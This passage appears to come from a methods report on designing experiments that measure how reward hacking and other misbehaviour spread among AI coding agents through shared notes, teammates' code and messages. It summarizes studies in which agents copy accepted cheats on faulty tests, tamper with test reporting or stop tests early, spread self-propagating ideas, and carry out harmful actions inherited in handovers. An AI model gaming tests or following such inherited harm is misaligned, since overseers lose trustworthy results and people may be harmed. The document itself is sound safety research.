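| Which agents can reach which stores | Effect of a link, and spillover through agents and stores | Other links matter only through how many are open for that agent and that store | Balanced on average across both agents and stores |

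### Who writes

The experimenter can seed an agent with the trick or plant a note about it in the store. A planted note is always there, in the words the experimenter chose, so its effect is easier to measure. But planting skips a step in how the trick spreads, because an agent that uses the trick may never write about it. Suppose seeded agents use the trick in 60% of runs and record it in half of those, so that a note enters the store in 30% of runs. If a planted note raises another agent's chance of using the trick by 20 percentage points, seeding an agent raises it by about 6.

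Both methods introduce the behaviour artificially. To study behaviour that agents develop on their own, the experimenter can take away some agents' permission to write. Boots did this to whole networks by allowing publication in only one network of each pair. Within a group, the company could make randomly chosen agents read-only. If the notes file spreads the trick, colleagues of the read-only agents should use it less often.

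If the company knows the task has several versions, it can randomize separately within each one so that neither group gets more of the tempting version by chance.

### Who may read

The company can also decide at random which members of a group may read the notes file. Readers and non-readers then work on the same task at the same hour, so a broken tool affects both alike.

This experiment measures the effect of everything in the file. Besides the trick, the file may contain time-saving hints, complaints about the tests, or a remark that the deadline is close, and any of these could change how an agent treats a faulty test. A difference between readers and non-readers therefore shows that reading the file changes behaviour, but not that the trick spread through it.

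Not every agent given access to a file will open it, which statisticians call non-compliance. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents a file recording their teammates' code, but they could submit without opening it. Agents that never open the file dilute the measured effect.

Suppose 20% of agents with access to the file write code for the faulty test, compared with 8% of agents without access. Access therefore raises the rate by 12 percentage points. If 70% of the agents with access open the file, and the file affects only the agents that open it, the whole 12 points comes from that 70%. The effect among readers is 12 / 0.7, or about 17 points.

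Comparing the agents that opened the file with those that could have but did not is not a randomized comparison, because the agents chose whether to open it. Suppose agents mostly open the file when they are stuck, and those that never open it write the bad code only 5% of the time. To match the overall averages, readers must write it 26.4% of the time, and the same kind of agent without access 9.3% of the time. Reading the file then accounts for only 17.1 points of the 21.4-point gap between readers and non-readers. The other 4.3 points arise because the kind of agent that gets stuck writes the bad code more often even without access to the file.

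Dividing by the share of readers assumes that access affects agents only through reading. That would be false if being told about a team record changed what agents did. Vaid found that one sentence about how the system accepts work had such an effect, even when the record was empty. The company should therefore give the same instructions to agents with and without access.

The division also assumes that agents without access never read the notes. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (Jiang, Imai and Malani, 2022) analyses a trial of health insurance in India in which the treatment was an offer to enrol, but households without an offer could still buy the insurance at the usual price. Agents without access might similarly find and read a copy of the notes in the repository. If 10% of them do, and access never makes an agent less likely to read, then access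 changes whether an agent reads for only 60% of agents. The effect among those agents is 12 / 0.6, or 20 points.

*Peer Encouragement Designs in Causal Inference with Partial Interference* (Kang and Imbens, 2016) proves that this kind of division still works when members of a group affect each other, as long as encouraging one member does not change whether another takes the treatment. For agents, this means a reader must not prompt its neighbours to open the file. The resulting estimate applies only when an agent's peers read about as much as they did in the experiment, and it might be different if every agent had access.

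The company can avoid the division by giving every agent a file with the same name, size and description, and putting the real notes in only half of the files. Agents decide whether to open the file before seeing its contents, so the same kind of agent opens it in both conditions. The company can then directly compare the agents that opened the file, which in the example means comparing 26.4% with 9.3%.

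### What readers receive

Once every agent has a file, the experimenter can vary its contents one feature at a time. In several experiments, Vaid planted a record containing the code of a real agent that had cheated, then changed a single feature, such as whether a label marked the code as accepted. Any difference larger than chance must come from that feature.

To measure the effect of a note about the trick, the company can replace it with a harmless note of the same length, in the same position and by the same apparent author. The measured effect depends on the substitute. Suppose 30% of agents use the trick after reading about it, 10% after reading a note about code formatting, and 4% after reading a warning about the faulty test. The effect of the note about the trick is then 20 points against the formatting note and 26 points against the warning. The extra 6 points come from the warning,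 so the formatting note is the better substitute for measuring spread.

Instead of writing the note about the trick itself, the company could wait for an agent to write one unprompted. Each time another agent opened the file, a coin toss would decide whether it got the real note or the substitute. Whatever caused the original behaviour would be the same for both groups of readers. However, the software that delivers the notes would have to recognize the trick, including in new notes by agents that had read the original. Taylor and Eckles describe a similar experiment on Facebook, in which chance decided whether the name of a friend who had already liked a page appeared beside an advertisement for it.

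If nobody knows which notes matter, the company can randomize whole notes files. It saves a snapshot of each group's file at the same hour. Fresh agents then start the same task, half of them with the tempting wording if there is one, and each gets a read-only snapshot chosen at random. If the copying account is right and the new agents respond as the old ones did, nearly 40% of those with a snapshot from an affected group will use the trick, compared with about 2.5% of the others. If the trigger account is right, the notes make no difference, and the rate is 20% with either kind of snapshot.

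Snapshots from another task or hour might refer to missing files or omit a recent outage, so agents might ignore them. All the agents should also get notes from a group other than their own. If some kept their own group's notes while others got another group's, the comparison would mix the effect of the notes' contents with the effect of their unfamiliarity.

A snapshot swap cannot separate contagion from direct interference, because notes from a group given tempting instructions might quote those instructions. Replacing individual notes would help tell the two apart.

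Experiments with frozen and live stores also measure different effects. Suppose each case leads, on average, to half a case among the agents that read about it. With a frozen store, one planted case produces an average of 0.5 further cases. With a live store, the newly affected agents also write notes that others read, so the average number of further cases approaches 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1.

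*When Both Sides Adapt* (Hannah Li, 2026) shows that the same distinction can reverse a comparison between chatbots. In its example, two models give usable answers to 90% of users' opening requests, but one gives excellent answers more often, which encourages users to bring it harder tasks. Over two rounds, that model's success rate is 81.1%, compared with 86.65% for the other, even though it does at least as well on every type of task. In a test that replayed the same requests to both models, the better one would not score lower. Li proves that the replayed test and the live test converge to different quantities, so collecting more data does not remove the difference.

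A frozen snapshot is therefore better for measuring how an agent responds to a given exposure, while a live store is better for predicting how many agents will end up with the behaviour.

### When the store is open

In a switchback experiment, the experimenter repeatedly turns a treatment on and off for a whole system. Hu and Wager trace the design to studies of dairy cows around 1940 (*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, 2022). Cows differ greatly in how much milk they give, so researchers fed the same cow different diets in turn. Online marketplaces now use switchbacks because their customers affect one another.

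For the notes files, the company would divide the week into periods and toss a coin for each one to decide whether the file is open. Each group is then compared with itself, so its model, prompts and any unchanging task wording are held fixed. A temporary event, such as an outage, can still fall in an open period by chance. Agents should not know the schedule, since an agent that expected the file to close at noon could copy the notes beforehand.

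The main difficulty is carry-over, where treatment in one period affects outcomes in a later one. Suppose 30% of tasks end in bad code while the file is open and 10% while it is closed, but the old rate persists for an hour after each switch. With four-hour periods, a closed period that follows an open one averages 15%, and an open period that follows a closed one averages 25%. About half of all periods follow one of the other kind, so the overall averages are about 27.5% for open periods and 12.5% for closed ones. The estimated effect is then about 15 percentage points, when the true effect is 20. Discarding the first hour of each period, which statisticians call a burn-in, removes the bias.

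Hu and Wager study systems in which carry-over fades exponentially. In these systems, halving the error of a standard switchback takes an experiment eight times as long. Without carry-over, it would take one four times as long, and adding burn-in periods brings the requirement close to that.

But their analysis excludes effects that accumulate or persist, and the effects of written notes can do both. A trick recorded at noon is still in the file at midnight, and closing or emptying the file doesn't remove it from the context of agents that have already read it. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents solved two problems in a single conversation, with an empty record for the second. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes,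 the figures were 39% and 32%.

Restarting the agents therefore seems to remove most of this carry-over, but the experimenter still has to reset the files. Emptying the store at every switch deletes the useful notes along with the trick, so each open period measures only the earliest stage of spread. Restoring a snapshot instead keeps the ordinary notes and gives each period the same starting point. The experimenter also has to restore the repository, the caches and anything else on the list of channels, or agents may pick up the trick again from there.

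If a full reset is impossible, the experimenter needs to know how long carry-over lasts. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes estimating this with a series of specially designed switchbacks. This could be slow, because precision depends on the number of separate assignments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that a switchback can produce many observations from only a few assignments. For example, a thousand tasks spread over ten periods involve only ten random assignments.

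*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists strong carry-over and high switching costs among the reasons to avoid switchback experiments. A company that can restart its agents and restore its files could usually run separate groups in parallel and finish sooner. Switchbacks make more sense for a live system that the company cannot duplicate, especially if its agents restart regularly anyway.

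### Which agents can reach which stores

Many agents use several stores and may carry a trick from one to another. In *Multiple Randomization Designs*, Masoero, Vijaykumar and colleagues (2024) developed a design for online marketplaces that also suits this situation. The experimenter randomly picks some buyers and, separately, some sellers, and treats a buyer–seller pair only if both were picked.

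Agents and stores can take the place of buyers and sellers. Suppose each agent works on several projects, each with its own notes file and faulty test. The company picks half the agents and half the files. An agent can read a project's file only if the company picked both the agent and the file. For each agent on each project, the company records whether the agent wrote code for the faulty test.

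| | File not picked | File picked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent not picked | 8% (cannot read) | 10% (cannot read) |
| Agent picked | 14% (cannot read) | 30% (can read) |

In three of the four cells, the agent cannot read the project's file, so reading that file cannot explain the differences between those cells. The 14% is 6 points above the 8%, which suggests that agents learn the trick from files they can read and use it on other projects. The 10% is 2 points above the 8%, which may be because agents without access pick up the trick from the code of colleagues who can read the file.

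The 22-point gap between the top left and bottom right cells includes both kinds of spillover. Masoero and colleagues remove them with the contrast 30 − 14 − 10 + 8 = 14 points, which is closer to the effect of reading the project's own file. If the company randomized only the agents, it would have just one kind of pair without access and could not detect these spillovers.

The design assumes that what happens between an agent and a store depends only on whether that link is open, how many of the agent's other links are open, and how many other agents can reach the store. Contagion can break this assumption because it can spread in chains. Suppose agent A learns the trick from the first project's file and writes it in the second project's file, where agent B finds it. B's behaviour on the second project then depends on whether A's link to the first file was open, even though that link involves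 neither B nor the second file. The assumption is more plausible early in a run, before such chains have had time to form.

Time can also replace one of the two populations. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) describes a design that randomizes across units and periods together and allows for carry-over. With the 40 groups, this design would open different notes files at different hours. A company-wide outage would then affect groups with open files and groups with closed files at the same time, whereas in a switchback of the whole company it would fall entirely on one condition.

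## Showing planted content to single agents

The simplest experiment on spread tests each agent alone, on its own copy of the task, rather than in a live group. The experimenter prepares fixed content, such as a notes file that describes a trick, and shows it to a randomly chosen subset of fresh agents. Because the agents can't influence one another, each counts as a separate observation. The difference in average behaviour between agents that see the content and agents that don't estimates the content's average effect.

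This design works better with fresh agents than with people, because two new agents with the same model, prompt and task are interchangeable until one reads something different. Random assignment still matters because the provider may update the model or the test server may slow down during the experiment. Every condition also needs the same mix of tasks.

### Controls that each remove one explanation

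An agent with the planted file differs from an agent with only the task in several ways. It has read instructions about a shared file, it has more text in its context, and it has seen a working trick under a colleague's name. Any of these could change what it does. To separate them, the company could run five conditions that each add one thing. Suppose the results are these:

| What the agent gets | Agents that use the trick | Added by this step |
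|---|---|---|
| The task only | 4% | |
| Instructions about a shared notes file, which is empty | 9% | 5 points from the instructions |
| A file of harmless notes | 10% | 1 point from having notes to read |
| The same file with the trick in place of one note, unsigned | 24% | 14 points from the trick |
| The same file with the trick under a colleague's name | 30% | 6 points from the source |

The gap between the first and last rows is 26 points, but 6 of those points are unrelated to the trick. A company that ran only those two conditions would mistake those 6 points for spread. The effect of the colleague's note is the 20 points between the third row and the last. Most of that effect would occur no matter who had signed the note, but it still counts as contagion if a colleague's behaviour put the note there, because contagion does not require the reader to care who the author was.

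### Cheating on a faulty test

Vaid ran 17 experiments on a task much like the company's. The programming problems came from *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a benchmark in which every correct program fails one visible test, so passing that test implies cheating. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

In team conditions, the shared record held the code from the previous round. The system marked code that passed the visible tests as accepted and the rest as rejected, so it rejected every honest solution and accepted every successful cheat.

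Before each experiment, Vaid committed a protocol that fixed the sample size, the main outcome, the comparisons, the analysis code and a predicted range for each result. With dozens of conditions, some differences will look striking by chance, and fixing the comparisons in advance stops the researcher from choosing them after seeing the data. Vaid planned the pooled analysis after the experiments, so only the comparisons within each experiment are confirmatory.

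The largest contrast comes from live teams of 4 or 16 agents that worked for three rounds. In these teams, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But Vaid did not assign which agents saw a cheat. That depended on what their teammates had done in the previous round, and if one agent is tempted to cheat on a problem, its teammates are likely to be tempted too.

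Differences between problems could produce a large gap by themselves. Suppose 60% of agents cheat on half the problems and 6% cheat on the other half, and the agents work in teams of four without influencing their teammates. About a third of agents would cheat overall, which matches the first round of Vaid's experiment. In the next round, 52% of the agents with a cheating teammate would cheat, compared with 10% of the rest.

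Later experiments avoided this problem because Vaid planted the record, as the previous section described. Most conditions had 84 agents, with six on each of the same 14 problems. Experiment 16 varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, with 78 agents per condition:

| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
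| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Showing the first cheat raised the rate by 41 to 77 points, and showing two more added only 4 to 10. The gpt-5.6-luna result is weak evidence about the effect of extra cheats, because after one cheat its rate was already only 4 points below the maximum. But gpt-5.6-terra could have risen another 42 points and rose by 10. If a company's agents behave like this, deleting two of three notes about a trick will barely reduce how often they use it.

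### One sentence in the instructions

In the live teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, compared with 7% of agents working alone. This difference does not necessarily mean that agents cheat more readily in company, even before they see what their teammates do.

However, the team agents' instructions, unlike the lone agents', included a sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In Experiment 3, Vaid gave this sentence to lone agents and removed it from the instructions of team agents that had an empty record. Thirty of the 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team agents.

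These two conditions differ both in the sentence and in the team, so the comparison between them cannot isolate the sentence. Setting them beside the earlier results fills in the other two combinations:

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% (4 of 60) | 44% (30 of 68) |
| In a team, with an empty record | 6% (4 of 68) | 33% (133 of 408) |

The planted sentence is associated with a large rise in both rows, but being in a team is not associated with a rise in either column. Only two of the four cells come from the same experiment, so small differences between the others mean little. Even so, the pattern is hard to explain by social influence.

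The sentence is a common cause of cheating because every member of a live team read it. A third of the members cheated before any had seen another's work. Someone who looked only at the final counts could have attributed all of this cheating to spread within the team.

It also changes the apparent effect of a planted cheat. With gpt-5.6-luna, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%, or 52 points. Compared with lone agents that had not read the sentence, the rise would have been 89 points, 37 of them due to the instructions.

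### Labels, sources and second tasks

Vaid also showed agents the same cheat with different labels. In Experiment 3, the record marked the cheat as accepted, marked it as rejected or left it unlabelled. Agents copied the accepted version most often, but most agents copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected. The unlabelled version also lacked the acceptance sentence, so Experiment 5 removed the labels and the sentence separately. With both in place, 81 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 74 without the labels and 68 without the sentence.

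Copying fell more, from 96% to 68%, when the record added that an audit had later reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer assigned the labels and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. The experiment had no matched group that saw no cheat, so we can't tell how many of the 59 would have cheated anyway.

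Vaid considers two reasons why agents copy. The acceptance may act as permission, or the code may show agents a method they would not have thought of. The acceptance sentence raised cheating even when there was no code to copy, which supports the first explanation. Permission also fits the effect of a written admission that the test was faulty, which cut copying from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1, though only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. There is also support for the second explanation, because an unsigned snippet of a working cheat raised cheating among lone agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

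In one comparison in Experiment 4, 48 of 84 agents copied a planted cheat that another agent had written, while 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. If Vaid had tested only the experimenters' version, the behaviour would have seemed much less likely to spread. If the company has a note that one of its own agents wrote, it should therefore plant that note.

The same experiment tested whether agents would also copy the code if they thought it was their own. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied the identical code when the record attributed it to their own earlier attempt. Most of the response therefore does not depend on believing that a teammate cheated. An agent could also pick up the behaviour by rereading its own old notes, so a company that isolates its agents from each other may also need to clear each agent's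 files.

As described in the previous section, agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on their next problem, where the record was empty. But many of them had probably cheated on the first problem themselves, and their own code was still in their context. Randomizing the first record shows that it affected behaviour on the second problem, but not whether the effect came from the cheat an agent had read or from the one it had then written.

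Other experiments added a message that opposed the cheat. Agents saw an unlabelled cheat together with a team chat. Of 84 agents, 54 cheated when there was no chat message, 53 when the cheater endorsed the approach, and 18 when an honest agent warned that the test was faulty. After the same kind of warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if the record marked it as accepted. An honest agent's note inside an accepted record had almost no effect, as 78 of 84 agents cheated with the note and 81 without it.

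### When low copying means inability

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) asked whether a method of cheating would carry over to new tasks. Unlike Vaid's agents, theirs were given no rule against cheating. They created two source agents from small open models, training each on synthetic documents about weaknesses in the testing software and then rewarding it for passing tests that had those weaknesses. One source learned mainly to tamper with how the software reports results, and the other mainly to stop the tests early.

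Each of 14 target models then received 3, 5 or 10 of a source's programs and was told that all of them had passed. Without feedback, the target wrote one program for a different task, so it could not copy an answer and had to carry over the method. Hu and colleagues counted a program as a cheat only if it contained a known cheating method, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter check.

| Target model | Tampering source, 3 examples | Tampering source, 10 examples | Early-stopping source, 10 examples |
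|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The tampering method spread more, perhaps because its code looks like ordinary test equipment that a programmer might reuse, whereas a command that stops the program has no obvious purpose in a solution. Going from three examples to ten adds text and honest code as well as cheats, so these columns are a less clean test of dose response than Vaid's.

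As controls, Hu and colleagues used source agents that had received only one of the two kinds of training. These sources rarely cheated, and no target that read their programs cheated more than 2.1% of the time. This rules out the possibility that reading a teammate's code is enough by itself to cause cheating. The comparison is imperfect because the control programs came from differently trained models and could differ in style as well as honesty.

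In a more closely controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues changed only one example, giving Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro either five honest programs or four honest programs and one cheat. They observed no cheating when all five programs were honest. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated on hard tasks when the fifth program was a cheat with comments defending it.

A rate near zero may mean that the target refuses to cheat, fails to notice the method in the examples, or tries it and fails to make it work. Llama-3.3-70B almost never cheated after reading code, but it could carry out the method when given directions. It cheated on 16.0% of problems in a single attempt when the tampering source wrote it a plan for the task at hand, and on none when an ordinary model wrote the plan.

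The table shows almost no effect of the examples on GPT-5.5, but the model did respond to them when revising code that had failed. After a failed first attempt, the agent received the test results and could revise its program for up to eight rounds. GPT-5.5 then cheated on 14.5% of the problems it had first failed if it had seen three examples from the tampering source, and on 24.9% if it had seen ten. Hu and colleagues do not report the same procedure with honest examples, so some of this cheating could be a response to failure alone.

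The company can check whether agents are able to use the trick by telling a separate set of agents to use it. If only half succeed, a copying rate of 10% is about a fifth of the rate agents reach when told to use the trick. If nearly all succeed, the same 10% means that most agents either did not notice the trick or chose not to use it.

The model families rank differently in Vaid's experiments and in those of Hu and colleagues. In Vaid's, every OpenAI model copied accepted cheats, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied far more than GPT-5.5. The two studies used different model versions, but they also gave different instructions, since Vaid's agents had an explicit rule and a permitted way to give up. Susceptibility therefore depends on the set-up as well as the model, and the company should measure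 it with its own prompts.

### Notices, live messages and unfinished work

Planted content can change behaviour without showing agents anything to copy. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) told purchasing agents about an environmental regulation and offered them certified suppliers at nearly twice the price of the others. Some agents also read that a peer had been fined, and others that a peer had escaped an audit. When the prompt described enforcement as weak, news of the fine raised compliance from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast. News of the escape lowered compliance by 28 percentage points for the same model and by 41 for Nemotron 3 Super, but had no significant effect on the other ten models.

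An agent that reads a notice about a peer's fine also learns that the authorities impose fines. Okamoto and colleagues compared this notice with no notice, so the effect could come from the mention of a peer or from the information about enforcement. A notice that says fines are common, without mentioning a peer, would help separate the two.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used live messages instead of fixed content. It studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on, such as a devotion to whales or a belief in AI supremacy. In one set-up, a seeded agent could only send messages to five colleagues on a coding project. In another, a seeded agent met one fresh agent at a time. Live messages are more realistic because the sender can answer objections, but each target receives a different exposure. If the sender never mentions the idea, the target looks resistant even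 though it was never exposed to it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded whether the sender or the target was responsible for each failed attempt to spread an idea. Senders that kept the idea in a file that the software inserts into their system prompt converted 55% of their targets. In 23% of attempts the sender failed to pass the idea on, and in 22% the target did not take it up. Senders that kept the idea in an ordinary file converted only 17%, and failed to pass it on in 68% of attempts. When senders did pass the idea on, targets took it up about 71% and 55% of the time, respectively. Most of the difference in conversion rates therefore came from the senders.

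They also varied the target's instructions. A short warning about self-spreading ideas almost eliminated adoption, and some warned targets persuaded the sender to delete the idea. An experiment with fixed content could not have shown that persuasion, because it has no sender to persuade.

Many of the messages used a mystical vocabulary of resonance, echoes and nodes, and Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether it helped the ideas spread. In the coding set-up, they had a model rewrite the messages without this vocabulary. Since any rewriting might weaken a message, they compared these versions with the originals and with rewrites that kept the vocabulary, a control worth copying. The vocabulary helped, especially for harmful ideas, but some messages spread well without it. All these messages had already gone through an automated search for wording that spreads, so the rates do not show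 how well an ordinary message would spread.

Wu and colleagues gave a recipient agent unfinished work and told it to continue. In each of 20 scenarios, a model with weakened safeguards had investigated a task and proposed a harmful action, and the recipient took over just before that action. In two other conditions, the recipient got either a legitimate task or a direct request for the same harm. The researchers counted only actions that the recipient itself carried out.

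In the four models with the most direct version of the test, harm occurred in 0 to 5% of the legitimate tasks, 10 to 90% of the direct requests and 40 to 95% of the handovers. Harm was 5 to 45 percentage points more common in handovers than in direct requests. The direct request is the more informative control because it holds the harmful goal fixed. With only the legitimate task for comparison, Wu and colleagues could not have told whether agents were following inherited work or obeying a harmful request.

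The handover still combines the earlier findings, the plan and the pending action. Wu and colleagues propose testing all eight combinations of these parts, along with a placebo in which the pending action has the same form but is safe. They have not yet run these conditions, but tests with shortened handovers hint at what they might find. DeepSeek V4 Flash did no harm after reading up to three quarters of the unfinished work, but did harm in 85% of scenarios after reading all of it, including the pending action. The absence of harm does not show that its agents resisted, because with the shortened versions they never completed the task safely and either ran out of time or left it unresolved.

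### From response to spread

Planting content measures only how an agent responds to an exposure. Whether a behaviour keeps spreading also depends on how many agents meet it and whether they pass it on. Suppose a note about the trick raises a reader's chance of using it by 20 points, and every agent that uses the trick writes such a note. If three agents read each note, each case leads to an average of 0.6 more, and the spread dies out. If ten read it, each case leads to an average of two more, and the number of new cases at first doubles at each step. An experiment with a planted note would measure the same 20-point effect in both situations.

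Experiments that plant the content also don't show how often it would arise on its own. Wu and colleagues point out that the true rate of harm could be as high as 13.9% even if none appears in 20 legitimate tasks. Behaviour could spread further in Vaid's networks of 256 agents and in Hu and colleagues' chains of agents, but those experiments also began with a planted cheater or a trained source.

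Agents that encounter the content in practice may also differ from those in the experiment. In the message-board incident from the first section, agents probably found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Suppose 10% of agents look for ways to cheat, and reading the board would raise their rate of cheating from 60% to 70% and other agents' rate from 4% to 25%. An experiment that showed the board to randomly chosen agents would find an average effect of about 20 percentage points. If only the agents looking for ways to cheat found the board in practice, the average effect on its readers would be 10 points.

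## Separating the pull of other agents from a shared leaning

When all copies of a model lean towards the same behaviour, their similarity can be mistaken for contagion. An experimenter can separate the two by randomizing what the other agents appear to be doing. A shared leaning acts on an agent whatever its peers do, so only influence can make its chance of adopting a behaviour depend on how many peers appear to have adopted it.

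### One agent's response to a majority

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured this response for opinions. They showed an agent a list of other agents, each with one of two opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory of earlier rounds and did not see its own last answer. The agents' names were random strings and the list was in random order, so neither could favour an opinion.

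Let *m* be the balance of opinion in the list, meaning the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. It runs from −1 to 1. The agent's chance of choosing the first opinion followed the curve

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β(*m* + *h*)) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The conformity β sets how steeply the chance rises with the majority, and *h* is the shared leaning, which is positive if it favours the first opinion. The agent is equally likely to choose either opinion when *m* = −*h*, so *h* is the size of the opposing majority that cancels the leaning.

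Suppose β = 1.5 and *h* = 0.2. The last column shows an agent that has the same leaning but ignores the list.

| Listed agents with the first opinion | *m* | Chance of choosing it, with influence | Chance of choosing it, without influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | 14% | 65% |
| 40% | −0.2 | 50% | 65% |
| 50% | 0 | 65% | 65% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 95% | 65% |

An experiment that only ever showed an even split would find 65% for both agents and could not tell them apart.

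To recover β and *h* from an agent's answers, the analyst can use the log-odds, which turn the curve into a straight line:

ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = 2β*m* + 2β*h*.

In the example, the log-odds are −1.8 at *m* = −0.8 and 0.6 at *m* = 0. They rise by 2.4 over a distance of 0.8, so the slope is 3 and β is 1.5. The height at *m* = 0 is 0.6, so *h* is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. If β is zero, the original formula gives 50% for any value of *h*, so it cannot describe an agent that has a leaning but ignores its peers. It is safer to estimate the line's height directly, which gives the agent in the last column a slope of 0 and a height of 0.6.

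De Marzo and colleagues fitted the curve to nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and several open models, using 100 pairs of opinions, from gun control and gun rights to cats and dogs. The curve fitted almost all combinations of model and opinion pair well. Five wordings of the prompt produced the S-shape, but β and *h* shifted somewhat between them, so the estimates depend on the prompt as well as the model.

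Other behaviours may follow a different curve. When Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in a team's record, the first cheat raised gpt-5.6-terra's log-odds of cheating by about 1.9, and the next two together added only 0.4. The company with 800 coding agents should therefore test several levels. It could write notes files in which 0, 5, 10, 15 or all 19 colleagues report using the trick, and assign the files at random within each version of the task. Influence would make agents use the trick more as the number of colleagues reporting it rises, while a tempting task wording would increase its use at every level.

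### Populations that stay stuck

In a live population, each agent's answer becomes part of the list the others see. When the balance is *m*, the average new answer is 2*P*(*m*) − 1 = tanh(β(*m* + *h*)), and the population settles where this equals *m*. With β = 1.5 and *h* = 0.2, that happens only at *m* = 0.94, so about 97% of agents end up with the first opinion, whatever the starting balance.

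With a weaker leaning of *h* = 0.1, the population has two stable outcomes, in which 95% or 12% of agents hold the first opinion. It reaches the lower outcome if fewer than about 34% of agents hold the first opinion at the start, even though its agents would choose that opinion 57% of the time if they saw an even split.

When agents do not remember their own opinions, it is evidence of influence if populations end up differently depending on their randomly chosen starting states. Reaching the same outcome from every start does not rule influence out. For example, populations of agents with *h* = 0.2 always end in the same place, even though these agents follow the majority just as strongly as those with *h* = 0.1.

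De Marzo and colleagues derive the border between these two cases. A population can stay stuck on the side it leans against if β is above 1 and |*h*| is smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) arctanh √(1 − 1/β).

At β = 1.5 the border is at 0.14, between the two leanings in the example. More than 60% of opinion pairs fell in the stuck region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

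They then tested whether these single-agent curves predicted how whole populations would behave. For each model, they took 20 random opinion pairs and ran ten simulations of each, starting with 95% of agents on the side the model leaned against. The border correctly separated the pairs where the population stayed on that side from those where it returned to the side the model favoured.

The curves also predicted how many stubborn agents (agents that never change their opinion) it takes to tip a population. In one example with Gemma 3 27B, 35 stubborn agents joined a population of 50 and moved it from favouring "gender self-identification" to favouring "biological sex classification". The population kept its new preference after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, which lies outside the stuck region, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

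This success is less surprising because the agents in the populations had no memory and received the same kind of list as the agents tested alone. Coding agents that remember their past work, or read only some of the other agents' notes, might not follow a curve measured this way.

### Reading a slope and an offset

Many agents know their own earlier opinion, so their starting opinions can affect their final ones even if the agents don't influence each other. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) proposes a diagnostic for groups of such agents. The experimenter gives groups different starting opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, lets the agents interact, and regresses each group's final average on its initial average.

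In Yang's model, an agent's new opinion is a weighted average of its neighbours' opinions, with weight γ, a leaning *p* that all agents share, with weight η, and its own starting opinion, with the remaining weight. If no agent has more total influence than another, the group average settles at a value *m*\* that satisfies

*m*\* = γ*m*\* + (1 − γ − η)*m*₀ + η*p*,

where *m*₀ is the initial average. Solving for *m*\* gives

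*m*\* = (1 − κ)*m*₀ + κ*p*, with κ = η / (1 − γ).

The slope of the regression is therefore 1 − κ. The offset, which is the average change from start to finish, is κ(*p* − *m*₀). A slope near 1 with an offset near 0 means the group kept its initial average. A slope near 0 means the group ended at the shared leaning wherever it began.

Groups of Claude agents that discussed whether the Earth is flat had a slope of −0.07, so κ was about 1. Asked alone, Claude rated the claim at about 2, and the groups started at 48 on average. The predicted offset is therefore 2 − 48 = −46, and Yang measured −46.2. The offsets varied greatly between claims and models:

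| Claim | DeepSeek | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

On the false claims, the leaning is near the bottom of the scale, so the limits of the scale could distort the result. Yang therefore repeated the test with facts whose answers are well inside the scale, such as the percentage of the Earth covered by water (71%). Groups of Qwen agents ended at the same value whether they started at 15 or 90 (a slope of 0.00). DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed near their starting averages (slopes of about 1).

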